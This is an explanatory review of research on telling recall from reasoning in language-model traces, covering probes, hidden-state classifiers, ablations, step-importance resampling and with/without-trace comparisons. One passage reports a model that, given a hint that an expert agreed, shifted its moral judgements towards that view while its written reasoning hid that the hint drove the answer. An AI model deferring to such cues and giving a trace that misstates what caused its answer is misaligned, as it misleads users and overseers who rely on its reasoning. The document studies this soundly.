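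When a model has an answer early, it may have recalled it or, if the answer is easy, worked it out while processing the question. The probe cannot distinguish the two, but changing the question can help. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), which found that models sometimes solve school mathematics problems without any reasoning trace, uses two kinds of edit. The first makes a small change to the meaning, which should change the answer of a model that works it out, while a model that recites may give the old answer. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, so a model that gives the same total for the numbers from 3 to 100, which add up to 5,047, is probably reciting. The second edit is a paraphrase, which should not affect a model that works out the answer but may confuse one that recites.

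The paraphrase test tests for memorisation in a narrow sense. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines it as near-exact retrieval of a sequence the model has seen, which usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. A model that has learned a fact in many phrasings would pass the test, even though a sentence stating that fact is still recall.

In 2025, models often failed problems whose meaning had been changed. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to school-level problems often cut scores by more than half, and by more than 60% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and found that models gave the standard answer more often than chance would explain. Current models may do much better, but the same tests would still be useful.

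### Finding the labels in hidden states

When a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Jeong and colleagues tested whether hidden states could be used to predict which of eight labels GPT-5 had given a span of text. People confirmed about three-quarters of a sample of GPT-5's labels. For each label, the researchers found the direction in which the hidden states of spans with that label differed from the rest. They then scored new spans by how far their hidden states lay in that direction.

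They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen span with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen span without it. Suppose two recall spans score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other spans score 0.6 and 0.1. The recall span has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the averages over the eight labels:

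| Information used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.899 |
| Words in the span | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.802 |
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.708 | 0.751 |

The 0.937 means only that spans with a label usually outscored spans without it, not that 93.7% of the labels were right. For Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.965 for recall alone and 0.927 for deduction alone.

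Jeong and colleagues used words and position as controls. If "therefore" marked every deduction, or if recall always came early, a classifier given only the words or only the position would do as well as one given the hidden states. Both did worse, though for Qwen2.5-7B the gap between words and hidden states was small. They also tested Qwen3-8B on spans containing words typical of a different label, and the AUROC was still 0.919. When they compared only spans from the same fifth of the trace, it was at least 0.916.

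The labels therefore correspond to something inside the model beyond individual words, but it is less clear that this is the act of recalling or deducing. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so any model that represents the meaning of the text well should have the information needed to recover them. The word classifier ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "A follows from B" from "B follows from A". The hidden states might predict the labels better simply because they represent the meaning of what the model has written.

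A stronger control would give the same traces to a model that did not write them. If its hidden states predicted the labels equally well, the signal could come just from reading the text.

Two other experiments do not remove this doubt. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a span from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, the signal for the span's label weakened. Context therefore helps to create the signal, but a reader would also need context to label the span. The researchers also applied the classifier to traces with wrong final answers. The AUROC for recall was 0.978 on spans with factual errors and 0.979 on spans without them, and for deduction it was 0.927 and 0.950. The recall signal is thus about equally clear whether the stated fact is true or false. This fits a label that ignores truth, so the signal cannot show that the model retrieved real knowledge.

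Jeong and colleagues warn that the labels approximate "textually expressed reasoning functions" and are not a record of latent cognitive states. This warning fits the evidence better than their bolder conclusion that the correspondence between text and internal structure is "faithful".

Disabling parts of a model is a more direct test of whether it recalls and reasons in different ways. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. Disabling the parts they had linked to recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered accuracy by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions. Disabling random parts of the same size lowered accuracy by 2% on both types of question.

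This suggests that the two abilities depend on partly separate machinery. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so 15% is four or five questions. Also, some of the reasoning questions were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which differ from questions about capital cities in more ways than how much reasoning they require. The experiment sorted whole questions, so it doesn't show which machinery produced a given sentence in a trace.

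### A step's type and its importance

Even if the model did make an inference when it wrote a sentence, the inference may not have affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this effect in mathematics problems. They stopped a trace before and after each step and had the model continue 50 times from each point. With $V_t$ for the share of continuations from just before step $t$ that reach the original answer, the step's importance is

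$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

In one trace, two similar steps began with "Alternatively, maybe". The first had no effect, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate of the share, so Du and colleagues pooled neighbouring steps and looked for lasting jumps in it. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential when its thinking mode was off.

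Du and colleagues then asked four Qwen models to rate each step's importance from the text. They scored each model's ranking by PR-AUC, which is roughly the average share of correct picks as one works down the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.02. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the main test set and 0.080 on another. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the measured importance is noisy. Du and colleagues put the realistic ceiling at about 0.5 to 0.6.

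Training models for the task raised the main-set score to about 0.3 on traces with wrong answers, but to no more than 0.10 on traces with right ones. Traces with wrong answers may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the final answer. None of the judges had more than 32 billion parameters, and those not trained for the task improved with size, so a much stronger judge might do better.

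A step's type can be read from the text and what comes before it, but its importance depends on what the model would have written otherwise, so these scores do not show that judges are bad at telling recall from inference. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. Working out one part may be necessary for the right answer, but if the model would have worked it out in any continuation, writing that step has an importance of zero, though its label can still be correct.

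Counts of correctly labeled steps don't measure how much each type of step contributed to the result. If 2% of steps are consequential, a trace with 40 recall steps and 60 inference steps would have about two, and both could be recall, even though 60% of the steps are inference.

A hint in the question can make a reasoning trace a poorer guide to what caused the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 personal anecdotes and asked whether each writer had behaved wrongly. Adding that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. The average trace shortened only from 19 steps to 16, but the share of traces with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. A judge could label every argument in such a trace correctly and still miss that the answer came mainly from the hint.

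Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode increased the share of responses that had a high chance of success throughout, from 24% to 61%. A high chance at the start shows that the model will probably find the answer, but the model may not have it yet, because each continuation still contains the rest of the reasoning. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. The probe results from Boppana and colleagues are better evidence of an early answer because the probe needs no further text.

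### Comparing answers with and without a trace

Some researchers try to separate knowledge from reasoning without labelling any text. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions twice, once with only a letter and once after writing out their reasoning. They count accuracy without a trace as knowledge and the change in accuracy as the contribution of reasoning:

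$$\delta = A_{\text{with trace}} - A_{\text{without trace}}.$$

On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made no difference in psychology and sociology, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science.

Gemma 9B gained only 0.3 points across all subjects because the trace corrected wrong answers on 9.5% of questions but turned right answers into wrong ones on 9.2%. Yang and colleagues call the second effect overthinking.

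Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a written trace shows whether writing the trace helps on a set of questions. If a judge labels most of the text in political science traces as inference, but the model does equally well without the traces, the written inferences may have contributed little.

The method is less convincing as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning, because a model can do some reasoning without writing it down. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a model must count the ways to assign 20 courses to 10 professors, two each. The model answers "A", for 20!/2¹⁰, without writing out any reasoning. It may have remembered a similar problem, worked out the answer internally or picked the most plausible formula, but the method counts all three as knowledge.

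The gain from a trace doesn't all come from reasoning either. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions that mostly need no chain of inferences. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without a trace to 26.2% with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Yang and colleagues' subtraction would count these gains as reasoning, although the filler contains no inference. The model apparently used the extra processing to retrieve facts.

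The facts stated in recall steps can also help the model answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the original traces, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, as measured by whether at least one of several attempts was right. Attributing every gain from a trace to inference therefore overlooks the contribution of recall.

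### Internal signals for whole benchmarks

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* compares a model's internal activity on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. One measure is sparsity, the share of values in a hidden state that are close to zero. Sparsity varied between benchmarks, but much of the variation depended on how the questions ended. Adding "Answer:" to every question largely changed the benchmarks' ranking by sparsity (the correlation with the original ranking was 0.37). Sparsity in the early layers did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the added word.

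In a second test, researchers trained a classifier to identify the correct option from the model's hidden state before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's best accuracy beat always choosing the most common option by 69 points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, the two knowledge benchmarks. The lead was 18 points on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, the reasoning benchmarks. It remained larger on the knowledge benchmarks when the researchers swapped the prompts.

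This fits the idea that a model can retrieve a fact before it writes but often needs to write text to work something out. A simpler explanation is that the classifier looks for the correct answer, so it should do better wherever the model can produce more of the correct answers, whether through recall or reasoning. BioMixQA's lead over LogiQA is also only four points for this model. The paper reports associations between benchmarks and internal patterns, and does not claim to have found their causes.

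The same paper also tests the answers without access to the model's internals. It replaces the correct option with "none of the above", which then becomes the right answer. A model that works out the answer independently should detect that it is missing. On SciQ, accuracy dropped sharply for all six models tested, even when they wrote out their reasoning first. They may have been matching the question to a familiar option, or they may be biased against choosing "none of the above". Reading the traces behind the new errors could help separate these explanations, since a trace that derives the missing answer and then picks another option would point to bias.
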